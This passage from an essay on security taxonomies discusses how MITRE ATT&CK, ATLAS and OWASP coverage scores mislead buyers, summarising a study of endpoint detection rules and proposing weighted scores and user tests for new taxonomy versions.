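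### Coverage scores give every technique the same weight

Many companies avoid relying on individual judgement by calculating a coverage score, the percentage of techniques a product can detect. But the score usually counts every technique equally, which is the same as setting λ to 1. If each category in the agent example were a technique, the split would raise the weight of agent attacks in the score from 20% to 43%, regardless of what anyone believed about them.

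In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined how well such scores measure security. They studied three commercial products that detect attacks on computers by matching events against rules, most of which have ATT&CK labels. They counted a technique as covered if at least one rule was labeled with that technique.

| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered, of 191 | Coverage | Coverage with high-risk rules only |
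|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column counts only rules that the vendor scored as high risk, meaning that an alert probably reflects a serious attack. About half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage came from rules that analysts are less likely to look at first. The rules date from October 2022, so the figures don't describe the current products.

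A coverage score also treats a technique with one rule the same as a technique with many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for detecting attackers who run malicious code through trusted Windows programs, and together they counted as coverage of one technique. Between 10% and 13% of techniques had only one rule, which might detect one way of carrying out the technique and miss the others.

Full coverage would not necessarily be better. There were 53 techniques that none of the three products covered, and Virkud and colleagues looked for the reasons in MITRE's descriptions. For 21 of them, the suggested detection methods did not work well, often because they would produce too many false alarms. Others take place where the product cannot detect them, as when an attacker studies a company's employees on social media. A vendor could still write rules for some of these techniques and advertise a higher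 score, but its customers would get more false alarms.

Virkud and colleagues observe that tactics with more techniques received more coverage. This is not good evidence that vendors follow the number of categories, because vendors can cover more techniques where there are more to cover. At least one product covered 32 of the 42 techniques under Defense Evasion (76%), compared with 12 of the 13 under Privilege Escalation (92%). The larger tactic had more techniques covered, but a smaller share of its total.

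### The same attack under different labels

Coverage scores are also hard to use for comparing products, because vendors often label the same attacks differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular criminal groups or malicious programs, that appeared by name in the rules of at least two of the products. Vendors agreed on only 37 of the 296 technique labels for these threats, or 12.5%. For 19 of the threats, no two products shared a label.

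This probably exaggerates the disagreement. A criminal group uses many techniques, and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its activity. For the group FIN7, the three products used 14 techniques between them and had none in common, but that does not mean the vendors disagreed about any particular action.

In other cases the disagreement was real. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule with a technique for controlling a hacked computer, while Splunk used one for stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, because attackers can use the program for either purpose.

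If a company's only rule for this kind of data theft is Elastic's, its dashboard will show a gap. Buying Splunk's product would fill the gap on the dashboard, although the two rules detect almost the same events. A MITRE employee told the researchers that such differences in labelling might even be a good thing. An experienced analyst can indeed learn from both labels, but a program that counts labels will treat the two rules as separate defences.

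### When a taxonomy becomes a shopping list

Buyers use these scores. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked, and they found 19 vendors that mentioned it in advertisements. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". MITRE advises against using ATT&CK this way and warns users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique.

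The study concerned conventional attacks, but the same arithmetic would apply to products that protect AI systems. Suppose a product detected 50 of the 66 techniques in ATLAS in September 2025, a coverage of 76%. If it still detected the same 50 in May 2026, when ATLAS had 101, its coverage would have fallen to 50% even though the product was no worse. Its vendor would have an incentive to write rules for the easiest new techniques first, regardless of which ones attackers used. A buyer comparing two scores should at least check that both refer to the same version of ATLAS.

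OWASP's lists are even easier to turn into a purchasing checklist, because a vendor can promise to cover all ten risks. A buyer who asked only about the headings would have stopped asking about stolen model files when OWASP dropped Model Theft. A tick beside a heading can also hide a weak defence, such as a prompt injection filter that checks what users type but not the web pages an agent reads.

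Buyers would learn more by testing each product against the same realistic attacks and recording which ones it detected. Such a test takes more work and covers only the attacks the testers thought of, but it does not depend on how a vendor labels its rules.

### Checks before releasing a new version

Maintainers can't stop people from calculating coverage scores, but they can publish weights that make the scores more meaningful. A simple weight is an attack's frequency multiplied by its severity. Suppose a taxonomy has ten techniques, two of which account for 30% of the expected harm each, while the other eight account for 5% each. A product that detects only the eight smaller ones scores 80% unweighted but 40% weighted. A product that detects the two large ones and one small one scores 30% unweighted but 65% weighted.

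The weights will often be uncertain, so maintainers should publish a range. They should mark the frequency of a new attack as unknown rather than zero, because with a zero, a product would gain nothing in the weighted score by detecting the attacks that defenders know least about.

Charts and lists should also show how many cases each category contains. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* proposes that people compare what they see with an equal division between groups and pay too little attention to the size of each group. Its first experiment, with 391 people, supported this. The study was about wealth, but if a risk dashboard shows its categories as a row of equally large boxes, a reader could easily make the same mistake.

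The students in the fault-tree experiment gave too little weight to the "Other" category, even though it was on their list and they had been warned that the named branches were incomplete. Maintainers can make such a category harder to overlook by describing its contents. In the earlier example of an incident database, the entry could read "Other: 60 cases, including 11 in which agents from different companies reacted to one another". A top-ten list could end with the share of known incidents that fall outside it.

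Before releasing a version with major splits or merges, maintainers should test how it changes users' priorities:

1. Divide a group of users at random, and give half of them the old list and half the new one, with the same summary of recent attacks.
2. Ask them to rank the risks, estimate how many of the next 100 incidents each category will account for, and divide 100 hours of work among the categories.
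3. Add the new categories back together to match the old ones, and compare the answers.

Asking about working hours is important because estimates and decisions can differ, as they did in Ding and Feldman's replication. Letting people answer with a range would not remove the bias, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in ranges too. Using two separate groups is also better than showing everyone both lists, because people who see both may try to keep their answers consistent.

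If answers typically vary by about 20 percentage points, maintainers need about 80 people in each group for the test to have a good chance of detecting a change from 26% to 35%. A small volunteer project may not find that many, but it could still use 20 users to spot large surprises. With so few users, a small difference would not show that the new list has no effect.

If users' priorities change, the maintainers have to decide whether they wanted the change. MITRE split Defense Evasion partly so that defenders would notice disabled security tools, so a shift towards those attacks would be a success. If the maintainers didn't want the shift, they can keep the new categories for analysts but group them under one heading in summaries. In the agent example, managers would still see five categories, and analysts could open the one for agents to see the three within it.
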